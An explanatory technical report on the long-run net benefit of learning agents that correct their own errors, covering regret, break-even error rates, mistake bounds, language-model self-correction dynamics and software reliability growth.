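# Long-run cumulative benefit from learning agents that correct their own errors

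## What net benefit is and when it grows without bound

A learning agent is a program, robot or other system that acts, receives a reward for each action, and uses the results to act better later. The reward is a number, positive for a gain and negative for a loss. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies such agents, mostly ask how to make them good at a task. This report is about the long-run benefit of agents that correct their own errors, which is the total gain from their later improvements minus the total loss from their mistakes, counted for as long as they keep running.

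The question matters most for tasks that, unlike a game of chess, have no natural end. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) lists some examples, including routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's inventory and controlling the temperature in a data centre. In tasks like these, even a tiny average gain or loss per step eventually outweighs any fixed gain or loss.

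### The basic terms

Suppose a program orders stock for a warehouse every morning. Its *cumulative reward*, or net benefit, is its total gains minus its total losses up to a given day. If it makes profits of 500 and 300 and then loses 200, its net benefit is 600. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an order in each situation. *Exploration* means trying actions whose results the program does not yet know, in order to learn from them. For example, it might place one order with an unfamiliar supplier.

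The usual model of the agent's surroundings is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. For the warehouse, the states are stock levels, the actions are possible orders, the rewards are daily profits, and customer demand determines the probabilities. "Markov" means that only the current state and action affect what comes next.

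An environment is *recoverable* if the agent can reach every situation again from every other, so that no mistake is permanent. For example, an overfull warehouse empties in a few weeks. The technical term is "communicating", which Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, define to mean that between any two states, some policy gets from one to the other in a finite expected number of steps. A *trap* is a state, or a set of states, with poor reward and no way out, such as bankruptcy after one ruinous order. Much of the theory assumes there are no traps. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, argued for going beyond that assumption because people can permanently lose an arm.

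*Regret* is the cumulative reward a stated comparison policy would have earned minus what the agent earned over the same number of steps. If the best ordering rule would have earned 100,000 in a year and the program earned 80,000, its regret is 20,000. Regret is *sublinear* when it grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step goes to zero. If a program is 1,000 behind after 100 days and 10,000 behind after 10,000 days, its average loss has fallen from 10 a day to 1 a day.

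Regret depends on the choice of comparison policy. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example that amounts to predicting the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. An ideal predictor has zero regret from the first toss if the comparison policy has no extra knowledge. Its regret per toss shrinks towards zero if the comparison policy knows the bias, and never vanishes if that policy can see all future tosses. The predictor's total reward is the same in all three cases. Most theorists compare the agent with the best policy available to someone who knew the environment from the start.

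### The accounting identity

Rearranging the definition of regret gives the equation on which everything else here rests:

cumulative reward after T steps = T × (average reward of the comparison policy) − regret

Boone and Maillard define regret as T times the best achievable average reward minus the rewards the agent collected. They can use this average instead of the best policy's actual total because, in a recoverable MDP, the two totals differ in expectation only by a bounded amount. One could also compare the agent with what the best policy would have collected under the same luck. *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that the difference between the two versions of regret depends only on the best policy's luck. Both versions therefore rank two learners the same way when the learners face the same luck.

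*Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) shows that expected regret is, up to a bounded amount, the sum of the shortfalls from each inferior action the agent takes, so it grows only when the agent makes such an error.

If regret is sublinear, the first term on the right grows in proportion to T and the second grows more slowly, so the sign of the comparison policy's average determines the long-run outcome. If that average is positive, the total grows without limit, at close to the best possible rate. If it is negative, the total falls without limit, however well the agent learns. If it is zero, the total is minus the regret, and learning can at most slow the losses. An agent converges to optimal play if and only if its regret is sublinear, as Boone and Maillard note, but this convergence does not guarantee a positive net benefit.

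An agent's total benefit can grow without bound even if its regret is linear. If the best policy earns 1 per step and the agent always earns 0.4 less, its regret grows linearly, but its total benefit still grows by 0.6 per step. Even an agent that never improves can do this if it starts out good enough.

### The break-even error rate

How good is good enough? Suppose each correct step brings a gain g and each error a loss c. If a share p of all steps goes wrong, the average reward per step is (1 − p)g − pc. Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the *break-even error rate*:

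p = g / (g + c)

With g = 1 and c = 9, the break-even error rate is 10 percent. An agent that errs on 5 percent of its steps nets 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50 per step. At 12 percent, it loses 0.20 per step. At 10 percent, the expected total stays at zero, and if errors are independent, the actual total moves up and down with no trend.

The accounting identity gives the same result. A policy that never errs earns g per step, and each error puts the agent g + c behind that policy because it misses the gain g and suffers the loss c. After T steps and M errors, the total is gT − (g + c)M, or T − 10M with the numbers above. The formula also shows that, in this simple model, the number of errors matters but their timing doesn't. An agent that gets its first 10,000 steps wrong and every later step right falls to −90,000, returns to zero at step 100,000, and then gains without limit. Its long-run average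 equals that of an agent that never erred. Kumar and colleagues give a similar example, also with 10,000 wasted steps, and count it as a limitation of the average as a measure of performance.

Some proposals for grading language models use the same arithmetic. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) recommends telling a model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with 1 point for a right answer, a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong one, and 0 for "I don't know". At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9, and answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of error is below 10 percent. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes an experiment with this kind of scoring, in which the researchers stated the penalty in the model's instructions and varied it while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. The option to abstain makes the exam setting easier than the warehouse,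 because the model can apply the 10 percent test to each question separately, whereas an agent that has to act every time must meet it over all its steps together.

Because real errors differ in size, c has to be the average loss per error, which makes the break-even rate sensitive to rare disasters. If 999 errors in a thousand each cause a loss of 9 and the remaining one causes a loss of 10,000, the average loss rises from 9 to about 19, and the break-even rate drops from 10 percent to 5. An agent with a steady error rate of 7 percent would then show a positive net benefit on almost any short record but a negative one in the long run.

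### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Claims that a learning agent "does well in the long run" can mean at least four things:

- The total grows without limit.
- The average reward approaches the best possible.
- The number of mistakes is finite.
- The agent survives, meaning that no irreversible loss ever happens.

Regret theorems mostly concern average performance. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that an agent with sublinear regret may still make arbitrarily many mistakes, and arbitrarily severe ones, as long as its average regret tends to zero. To model survival, they replace the sum of rewards with the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. If any of those chances is zero, the whole product is zero, and later gains can't make up for it as they could in a sum.

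Whether mistakes ever stop depends heavily on noise. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) covers a noiseless case, in which a learner must label a sequence of examples and some rule from a known class fits all of them. For some classes, some strategy makes only finitely many mistakes on any such sequence, while for all others an adversary can force a mistake in every round. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (2023) studies learners whose number of errors is finite but depends on which rule is true, so there may be no single bound that can be stated in advance.

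When rewards are noisy, a learner usually can't be expected to make only a finite number of mistakes. The standard model is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among a few options with random payoffs. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985, as Boone and Maillard recount, that any learner with small long-run regret across a class of bandits has expected regret that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of T. Such a learner keeps choosing inferior options for as long as it runs, though less and less often.

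An agent can keep making mistakes forever and still gain without limit at very nearly the best possible rate. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent with two options, one worth 0 and the other worth 1, that picks the worthless one on steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on forever. It errs 20 times in its first million steps. Even if each error subtracted 9 from its total, it would have 999,800 out of a possible 1,000,000.

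The opposite case is an agent that learns well but keeps losing. Suppose it must play one of two slot machines at every step, and one takes 1 per play on average while the other takes 3. It soon settles on the machine that takes 1, its regret is sublinear, and after a million plays it has lost about a million. The remedy is to change the options, since allowing the agent not to play would raise its best average from −1 to 0. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022) contains a similar result for an agent that starts with a budget and must stop when the budget is gone. If each option, played alone, is certain to end in ruin, so is every way of switching among them.

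An agent's total benefit can also level off even if the agent does everything right. Suppose the first step brings a gain of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/4, and so on, as might happen to a program that keeps tuning one fixed piece of software. The total never passes 2, even though the agent survives, makes no mistakes, and has zero regret against the best policy (which faces the same shrinking gains). If the gains shrank more slowly, as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and so on, the total would eventually pass every bound, though it would reach only about 14 after a million steps. The long-run average gain per step is zero in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the total is bounded.

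Some reward sequences have no long-run average. Hutter constructs one from runs that double in length: a single 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, and so on. The total grows without limit, but the average keeps swinging between one third and two thirds.

"The best possible" can also mean either the best from the start or the best from the current state. Leike and colleagues warn that all actions inside a trap are equally bad, so a trapped agent counts as acting optimally by any standard that looks only forward. Regret counted from the first step does penalize the trapped agent, because it falls behind by a fixed amount at every step. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) therefore assumes that the best achievable average is the same from every state. Without that assumption, a learner that doesn't yet know its environment can enter a region where even perfect play earns less.

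### Expected results and typical runs

Most of these results concern expected values, which are averages over many imagined runs, but a deployed agent gets only one run. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, use a coin-tossing game to show how much a typical run can differ from the average. The agent starts with 100 and stakes everything on each toss. Heads adds 50 percent and tails takes away 40 percent. After two tosses, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their mean is 110.25, which is growth of 5 percent per toss, yet only one of the four is above 100. A head and a tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the typical run shrinks by about 5 percent per toss. After 100 tosses, the expected wealth is about 13,000 and the typical wealth is about 0.5. Baumann and colleagues also trained an agent on this game with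 proximal policy optimization, a widely used learning algorithm. It learned to play less recklessly than staking everything on each toss, but still tended to finish with less than it started with.

The problem arises because the stakes scale with what the agent already has. If the stake were fixed at 10, each toss would add 5 or subtract 4, and the agent's total would rise in line with the average in almost every run, provided the agent could always cover the stake.

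Even with fixed stakes, rare runs can go badly wrong. Fan and Glynn (2021) proved in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* that for algorithms with the lowest possible expected regret, which grows logarithmically, the chance of a regret larger than x falls only roughly as 1/x. Over T steps, the chance of a regret proportional to T is therefore on the order of 1/T. The most likely cause is an unlucky start, in which the best option gives low rewards the first few times and the algorithm then seldom tries it again. More exploration reduces this risk but raises expected regret. Doubling it brings the chance of a regret larger than x down to roughly 1/x².

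The average per task is also misleading when an agent can be destroyed. Baumann and colleagues imagine a delivery robot that can take a short route or a safe one. The short route earns 90 points per delivery but carries a 1 percent chance of destruction on each trip, so it averages about 89 points per trip. The safe route earns 80. A robot that always takes the short route can expect to complete 99 deliveries before it is destroyed, for a total of 8,910 points. A robot that always takes the safe route passes that total on trip 112, and its total keeps growing.

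### Why discounting hides the question

In most reinforcement learning, designers multiply a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100. In general, if no reward exceeds r, no total exceeds r/(1 − γ). The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this finiteness as the first reason to discount, and Naik and colleagues also trace the practice to the fact that the undiscounted sum can grow to infinity in continuing tasks. Because discounting makes every such total finite, a discounted total can't show whether the undiscounted sum grows to infinity.

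Discounting can also hide an assumption about how long the agent will survive. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) observes that discounting suits a process that ends with probability 1 − γ at each step, such as a robot that can break down. A factor of 0.99 corresponds to a 1 percent chance of ending at each step and an average life of 100 steps, hence the total of 100. If the agent has no such chance of breaking down, the discount undervalues its future. Naik and colleagues illustrate how this distorts choices using an agent that can take 1 point now or 2 points five steps later. If γ is small enough, the agent takes the single point every time.

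They recommend maximising average reward instead, and *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) makes the same case for continuing tasks. But without discounting, an agent may put off collecting a reward forever, a problem Hutter sums up by saying that immortal agents are lazy. Suppose an agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward is worth (k − 1)/k at step k. Waiting one more step always increases the reward slightly, so an agent with an infinite future waits forever and collects nothing, although it could have collected 0.99 at step 100.

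## How quickly mistakes must become rarer

Many errors do limited harm, and the agent soon finds out what it should have done. Suppose a program forecasts each evening whether a warehouse will be busy the next day. A wrong forecast wastes some overtime or delays some parcels, and the program learns the right answer a day later. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that catastrophe is impossible in this standard setting, because rewards are bounded and the agent faces the same situations as the policy it is compared with. An error today therefore doesn't put the agent in a worse situation tomorrow. With fixed gains and losses, net benefit then depends only on the number of mistakes.

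### Adding up the learning curve

A *learning curve* gives the probability of an error after a given amount of experience. If p(t) is the probability of an error at step t, the expected number of mistakes in T steps is p(1) + p(2) + … + p(T), even if the errors aren't independent.

What matters is how p(t) compares with 1/t. If it falls as a higher power of 1/t, such as 1/t², the sum stays finite forever. If it falls as 1/t, the sum grows like the logarithm of T. If it falls more slowly, as 1/t^a with a below 1, the sum grows like T^(1 − a). (The border is delicate: 1/(t ln t) falls slightly faster than 1/t, and its sum still grows without limit, though extremely slowly.)

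The table compares three agents that start with an error rate of 50 percent. The last two columns use a gain of 1 for each correct step and a loss of 9 for each error.

| Error rate at step t | Expected mistakes in 10,000 steps | Expected mistakes in a million steps | Lowest expected total | Expected total back to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/t² | 0.8 | 0.8 | −4 at step 2 | near step 8 |
| 0.5/t | 5 | 7 | −6 at step 5 | near step 18 |
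| 0.5/√t | 100 | 1,000 | −18 at step 25 | near step 85 |

### The early debt

At an error rate of 0.5/√t, the expected reward at step t is 1 − 10 × 0.5/√t, or 1 − 5/√t. This is −4 at the first step and −1.5 at the fourth. It reaches zero at step 25, when the error rate has fallen to 10 percent, the break-even rate for these stakes. The expected total reward therefore falls until about step 25 and rises afterwards. After T steps it is roughly T − 10√T + 7, which has a minimum near −18, returns to zero near step 85, and reaches about 9,000 after 10,000 steps.

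Single runs vary a lot around this path. If the errors are independent, the agent makes 4.3 mistakes on average in the first 25 steps, with a standard deviation of 1.8. Each mistake sets it back by 10, so a total between 0 and −36 after 25 steps would be unremarkable.

The cumulative shortfall is very sensitive to the loss per error. If each error loses 99 instead of 9, the break-even error rate is 1 percent, and the same learning curve doesn't reach it until step 2,500. By then the expected total is about −2,430, and it returns to zero only near step 9,850. An 11-fold increase in the loss per error therefore makes the maximum shortfall more than 130 times as large.

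For errors of this kind, the speed of learning determines how large the debt gets and how long it lasts, while the limiting error rate determines whether the benefit is unbounded. If the error rate tends to zero, however slowly, the average reward tends to the full gain and the total eventually grows past any bound. This can take a very long time. For example, an error rate of 0.5/ln(ln t) tends to zero but doesn't drop below 10 percent until about step 10^64.

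### Why some curves fall faster than others

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) studies nearly the simplest possible learner. It stores every answer, repeats the answer when the same item comes up again, and errs whenever an item is new. If item i comes up with probability θ_i, the chance of an error after n examples is the sum of θ_i(1 − θ_i)^n over all items, because an item causes an error only if it is absent from the first n draws and appears in the next. The total number of mistakes is the number of different items the learner has seen.

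How fast this learner's error rate falls depends on how often items recur. With m equally common items, the error rate falls exponentially and the learner never makes more than m mistakes in total. If each item is half as common as the one before (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …), the error rate falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of steps, and the learner makes about 20 mistakes in a million steps. If the frequency of the i-th most common item falls as 1/i², the error rate falls as 1/√n, and the learner makes about 140 mistakes in 10,000 steps and 1,400 in a million. Hutter notes that much real data, including word frequencies, follows a power law like this last one.

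Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, derives the same relation and concludes that the shape of a learning curve mainly reflects the environment and only secondarily the learner. This means that an agent that never repeats a mistake can still keep making mistakes that reduce its net benefit forever, because new situations keep turning up.

But a learner that only memorises is a poor model of most agents. Novikov lists the absence of transfer and generalisation among his model's limits, and Hutter calls his own a toy model. An agent that can use one answer to work out many others may need to make far fewer mistakes to learn.

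### The halving algorithm

Suppose the agent has a list of N hypotheses, each of which is a rule that answers every possible question with yes or no, and suppose one of them is exactly right. The halving algorithm works as follows:

1. Keep every hypothesis that has agreed with all the answers so far.
2. When a question comes, let the remaining hypotheses vote, and give the majority's answer.
3. When the correct answer arrives, delete every hypothesis that voted for the other one.

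Each time the agent errs, the majority of the remaining hypotheses was wrong, so at least half of them are eliminated. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) uses this to bound the number of mistakes. The bound also requires that the true hypothesis is never eliminated, which *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) states explicitly. If the agent starts with N hypotheses, at most N/2^M remain after M mistakes. At least one must remain, so M is at most log₂ N, which is 20 for 1,048,576 hypotheses and 30 for about a billion.

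The bound holds for any sequence of questions, including one that an opponent chooses to do the most harm. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, an agent with a million hypotheses therefore has a total of at least T − 200 after T steps. In the worst case it errs 20 times in a row, falls to −180, and is back at zero by step 200. The twentieth mistake could also come as late as step ten million, if no earlier question exposes the last wrong hypothesis.

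The price is computation, since the agent has to consult every surviving hypothesis at every step.

### Littlestone's dimension

Bounding mistakes by the logarithm of the number of hypotheses is often too pessimistic. Suppose exactly one of a million suppliers is fraudulent, and each hypothesis names a different one. This bound is 20 mistakes, but an agent that calls every supplier honest until proved wrong makes only one. If there are infinitely many hypotheses, the logarithm gives no bound.

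*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) replaced the count with a measure of how long an opponent can keep a learner answering wrongly. In each round, the opponent asks a yes-or-no question, waits for the learner's answer, and declares the other answer correct. It may choose each question based on earlier rounds, but at least one hypothesis must always fit all the declared answers. The *Littlestone dimension* is the largest number of rounds the opponent can keep this up, whatever the learner answers. The opponent's plan can be drawn as a tree of questions that branches at each yes or no, where each path from top to bottom fits at least one hypothesis.

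If the dimension is d, the opponent can force d mistakes, and a learner can avoid making more. For each question, the learner splits the remaining hypotheses into those that answer yes and those that answer no. The two groups can't both have dimension d, because the opponent could then ask this question first and follow either group's tree, for a total of d + 1 rounds. So the learner gives the answer of the group with the larger dimension. If that answer is wrong, the remaining hypotheses have a smaller dimension than before, which can happen at most d times. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) recounts that d is the best possible bound for learners that don't randomise their answers. The halving argument shows that d never exceeds log₂ N.

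Some very simple sets of hypotheses have infinite dimension. Suppose goods spoil above some exact temperature, which could be any real number between 0 and 1. The opponent asks about 0.5, declares the learner wrong, and then does the same at the midpoint of whichever half remains, so the learner errs at every step, forever.

Real questions seldom come from such an opponent. *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (Hanneke, Moran and Shafer, 2023) studies the case where the list of questions is fixed and known in advance, as when an airport knows its flight schedule but not which days will be busy at passport control. A list of n temperatures divides all thresholds into n + 1 groups, and thresholds in the same group give the same answers to the whole list. Halving over these groups makes at most log₂(n + 1) mistakes, or 9 in 1,000 questions, where the opponent above could force 1,000.

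Hanneke and colleagues proved that, for any set of hypotheses, the worst-case number of mistakes on a known list of n questions either stays bounded, grows as log n, or equals n. It stays bounded if the Littlestone dimension is finite. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of questions that the hypotheses can answer in every possible combination. Mistakes grow logarithmically if the VC dimension is finite, but the opponent can force a mistake on every question if it is infinite.

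### Three possible learning curves

Questions often come at random from one fixed source, rather than from an opponent or a known list. For this case, *A Theory of Universal Learning* proves that, apart from trivial sets with one or two hypotheses, the best achievable learning curve always takes one of three forms: it falls exponentially, falls as 1/n, or can fall arbitrarily slowly. The theorem assumes that the set contains hypotheses with error arbitrarily close to zero.

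An agent that relearns after every step errs at step t with the probability that the curve gives for t − 1 examples, so each form translates into a total:

- **Exponential.** If the error rate after n examples is at most C·e^(−cn), the expected number of mistakes never exceeds C/(1 − e^(−c)), however long the agent runs. Every finite set of hypotheses is of this kind. So is the infinite set of thresholds at whole numbers.
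- **1/n.** The expected number of mistakes grows at most like log T. Thresholds at arbitrary real numbers belong here, the same hypotheses for which an opponent could force an error at every step.
- **Arbitrarily slow.** The error rate still tends to zero for a suitable learner, so mistakes become a vanishing share of all steps. But for any learner and any rate of decline, however slow, some source of data keeps pushing the error rate above it. The set of all possible rules on an infinite list of questions is an example.

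The logarithm in the 1/n case also roughly describes single runs. *Online Learning in Dynamically Changing Environments* (2023) shows that if the VC dimension is finite, one particular algorithm makes at most on the order of log T mistakes with high probability.

The numbers C and c depend on the source of the data, which the agent doesn't know. Suppose the agent has a finite set of N hypotheses, and let ε be the smallest error rate of any hypothesis that is ever wrong. The chance that some wrong hypothesis survives n examples is at most N(1 − ε)^n. With a million hypotheses and ε = 0.1, this bound drops below 1 after about 130 examples. With ε = 0.001, it takes almost 14,000. The value of ε depends on how often the agent sees questions on which a nearly right hypothesis and the right one disagree, and the agent can't work out that frequency from the hypotheses alone.

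No single exponential curve can be guaranteed for all sources. An item with probability 1/n is still missing after n examples about 37 percent of the time, so for every n there is a source whose error rate after n examples is of order 1/n. The worst-case error rate over all sources therefore falls only as 1/n, even though the error rate on each source falls exponentially.

Not knowing the constants matters less for net benefit when the Littlestone dimension is finite. The agent with a million hypotheses makes at most 20 mistakes whether ε is 0.1 or 0.001. Rare disagreements take long to resolve, but they also rarely lead to mistakes. With whole-number thresholds, though, the total number of mistakes depends on the source. A sensible learner answers "below the threshold" until its first mistake, at some number x, and then needs at most log₂ x further mistakes to find the threshold by halving.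 Since x could be any whole number, nobody can state the bound in advance.

### Errors that learning never removes

From the halving algorithm on, this section has assumed that some hypothesis is exactly right or arbitrarily close to it. Halving fails without that assumption. If the best hypothesis is right 97 percent of the time, the algorithm deletes it at its first wrong answer, after about 33 questions on average, and may end up with no hypotheses. The same happens if correct answers are garbled before they reach the agent. The usual fix is to reduce a hypothesis's weight in the vote after an error instead of deleting it.

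The agent loses the fixed limit on mistakes. Against an opponent, Hanneke and colleagues report, the best guarantee is that the agent's mistakes exceed those of the best hypothesis by at most order √(dT), where d is again the Littlestone dimension. For randomly drawn data, Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, found four rates at which the excess error can fall: exponentially, almost exponentially, faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slowly. The expected excess number of mistakes is finite at the first two rates and grows more slowly than √T at the third. At the slowest rate, it is only guaranteed to grow more slowly than T.

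Learning cannot bring an agent's error rate below that of the best hypothesis available to it. Some of the remaining errors come from noise, because identical situations can have different outcomes, and others occur because the agent's set of hypotheses is too limited to contain the right rule.

Forgetting can also put a floor under the error rate. In one of Novikov's models, each time a situation comes up, an agent that hasn't mastered it does so with probability w, and an agent that has mastered it forgets it with probability u. The error rate settles at u/(w + u). With w = 0.9 and u = 0.1, that is 10 percent, the break-even rate when each correct step gains 1 and each mistake loses 9. Halving u lowers the floor to 5.3 percent and raises the agent's long-run average gain from zero to 0.47 per step.

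Designers can choose how low some error floors are. Many learning systems adjust their parameters a little after each example. Novikov gives the standard result that if the size of these adjustments stays constant, the excess loss falls exponentially to a floor proportional to that size. The floor exists because noisy examples keep moving the parameters away from their best values. Smaller adjustments lower the floor but take longer to reach it. If the adjustments shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of examples seen, the floor disappears, but the excess loss falls only as 1/t.

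With a floor e, the expected total after T steps becomes

[g − (g + c)e] × T − (g + c) × (expected excess mistakes)

The first term determines whether the total eventually rises or falls whenever e differs from the break-even rate. With the earlier stakes and an error rate of e + 0.5/√t, a floor of 8 percent leaves an eventual gain of 0.2 per step. The cumulative loss first reaches about 118 at step 625, compared with 18 for the agent without a floor, and the agent doesn't recover it until about step 2,430. With a floor of 12 percent, the agent loses 0.2 per step forever, on top of its losses from learning. At exactly 10 percent, the first term vanishes, and the total falls without limit, though more and more slowly, to about −990 after 10,000 steps. The speed of learning affects whether the total is bounded only in this last case, where the expected total would level off if the excess mistakes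 had a finite sum.

When an agent's error rate is close to break-even, it takes a long record to tell whether the rate is above or below it. Even after learning has stopped, measuring an error rate of about 10 percent to within one percentage point takes some 3,600 independent steps. An agent whose error rate levels off at 9 percent gains 0.1 per step indefinitely, while one that levels off at 11 percent loses the same amount.

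## When corrections fail or introduce new errors

Most of the learners described so far receive the right answer after each mistake. Many real agents instead have to judge for themselves whether they made a mistake and then find a better answer, and they can fail at either step. They can also change a right answer to a wrong one.

### Keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones

Suppose a language model answers a set of questions and is then given each question again, along with its first answer, to revise. It keeps a right answer with probability k and fixes a wrong one with probability f. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the accuracy after any number of rounds of revision from k, f and the starting accuracy.

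If a share a of the answers is right before a round, the share afterwards is

k × a + f × (1 − a)

The first term counts the right answers that survive, and the second counts the wrong answers that the model fixes. Accuracy stops changing when this expression equals a, which happens at

a* = f / (1 − k + f)

Each round multiplies the distance between the current accuracy and a* by k − f, where k is the probability that the model keeps a right answer and f is the probability that it fixes a wrong one. If k is larger than f, as Yang and colleagues expect, accuracy moves steadily towards a* from any starting point, and it moves faster when k − f is smaller.

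An agent that keeps 95 percent of its right answers in each round (k = 0.95) and fixes 30 percent of its wrong ones (f = 0.30) approaches an accuracy of 0.30/0.35, or about 0.86. If it starts at 0.50, it reaches 0.63, 0.71 and 0.76 in the first three rounds. With k = 0.80 and f = 0.10, the limit is 0.33, and an agent's corrections lower its accuracy from 0.50 to 0.45, 0.42 and 0.39, because it spoils 20 percent of its right answers and fixes only 10 percent of its wrong ones.

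Even the better corrector lowers accuracy if the agent is already highly accurate. An agent with 90 percent accuracy has nine right answers for every wrong one, so one round with k = 0.95 and f = 0.30 spoils more answers than it fixes, and accuracy falls to 88.5 percent.

The long-run error rate is (1 − k)/(1 − k + f), which has the same form as the floor that forgetting produces in Novikov's model. It lies below the break-even rate g/(g + c) when

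(1 − k) / f < g / c

If a right answer gains 1 and a wrong one loses 9, the chance of spoiling a right answer must therefore be less than a ninth of the chance of fixing a wrong one for a net gain. The better corrector above has a ratio of one sixth, so its error rate settles at 14 percent and it loses about 0.43 per answer. Raising k from 0.95 to 0.97 would turn that loss into a gain of about 0.09.

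If an outside check stops the agent from changing right answers, k is 1 and each round multiplies the error rate by 1 − f. An agent that fixes only 10 percent of its errors per round then goes from 50 percent accuracy to above 90 percent in 16 rounds.

### How well the model fits

Yang and colleagues estimated k and f from a single round of revision and used them to predict accuracy in later rounds. They tested eight language models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, on eight sets of questions on subjects from school mathematics to programming, though not in every combination. The predictions were close to the accuracy measured over five rounds. When they set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy to various values between 0 and 100 percent, its accuracy converged to the same final value each time. Adding "Are you sure?" to the prompt made the model abandon right answers, and its accuracy on the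 mathematics problems fell from round to round.

The model's weak point is that it assumes k and f stay constant. Even if they are constant for each question, the overall f falls as the easy errors get fixed. If the agent has a 60 percent chance of fixing each of one half of its errors and no chance of fixing the other half, f starts at 0.30 and drops to 0.17 after one round, and half of the original errors are never fixed.

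Yang and colleagues found almost no such drop for Llama3-8B. But Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found a large one in coding agents (language models that write and edit software). They told two agents that their code was wrong, and repeated the message after every failed repair. The agents fixed about 30 percent of their mistakes in the first round. If they had kept fixing that share of the remaining mistakes in each round, they would have fixed 94 percent within eight rounds. They fixed only 54 to 59 percent, and no round after the fourth added more than 3 percentage points. A limit calculated from the first round can therefore be far too high.

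### Removing faults as they show themselves

Revising an answer affects only that answer, but removing the cause of an error prevents the same error from happening again. Software engineers have long studied this as *reliability growth*. A program starts with a number of faults, each of which eventually causes a failure. Programmers then fix the fault, and failures become rarer.

Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), derived a limit on the failure rate that requires no knowledge of how active each fault is. They assume that each fault causes failures at its own constant rate λ, that programmers remove it as soon as it causes one, and that removing it doesn't affect the others. The derivation has four steps:

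1. A fault with rate λ is still present after a usage time T with probability e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718.
2. It therefore contributes λe^(−λT) to the expected failure rate at that time.
3. This contribution is small if λ is large, because the fault has probably gone, and small if λ is tiny, because the fault seldom matters. It is largest at λ = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT).
4. With N faults, the expected failure rate is at most N/(eT).

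A program that starts with 100 faults will, after 1,000 hours of use, fail at most once every 27 hours on average. After 10,000 hours, that falls to at most once every 270 hours. The mathematics is nearly the same as for Hutter's memorising learner, with faults in place of items. The total number of failures can't exceed the number of faults the program starts with, since each fault causes only one.

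The bound is usually pessimistic, because a program reaches it only if every remaining fault has a rate of exactly 1/T. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the true failure rate is about a quarter of the bound.

They also compared the bound with records of real failures. In an experiment on three versions of one program, with 31 faults between them, most intervals between failures were longer than the predicted minimum average. The only interval far below that minimum came from a fault that a repair had introduced. In a telephone switching system, the average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the predicted minimum, but it fell when engineers installed switches at new sites, probably because new configurations exposed new faults.

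Bishop and Bloomfield made these comparisons with hindsight. They knew the number of faults in the experiment, and for the telephone system they assumed one and a half times the number already found. Forecasting requires estimating the number of faults, N, beforehand, and *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) notes that the bound is invalid if more faults turn up than estimated. It isn't clear how to count the faults in a neural network.

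Slow diagnosis weakens the bound. If each fault causes d failures on average before someone identifies and removes it, the bound rises in proportion to d, to Nd/(eT).

### Repairs that add new faults

Bishop and Bloomfield argue that a bad repair, which replaces one fault with another, makes little difference in the long run. The same bound applies to the new fault, with time measured from the repair. The argument holds if bad repairs are occasional, but if every repair introduced another fault, the program would never be free of faults.

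Suppose each repair adds r new faults on average. The original N faults lead to rN new ones, repairing those adds r²N more, and so on. If r is below 1, the expected total is

N + rN + r²N + … = N / (1 − r)

For a program that starts with 100 faults, this comes to about 105 at r = 0.05, 200 at r = 0.5 and 1,000 at r = 0.9. The expected loss from failures is finite in each case, so a program that gains something each time it works correctly still gains without limit.

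At r = 1 the sum has no limit. If each repair replaces a fault with an equally active one, the failure rate never falls. If r is above 1 and the new faults are as active as the old ones, the expected failure rate rises.

How often the new faults cause failures matters as much as their number. Suppose every repair removes one fault and introduces another that causes failures a tenth as often. Then r is 1, but the average wait for the next failure grows tenfold with each repair. Failures never stop, but their number grows only logarithmically with running time, and the program's cumulative benefit still increases without limit.

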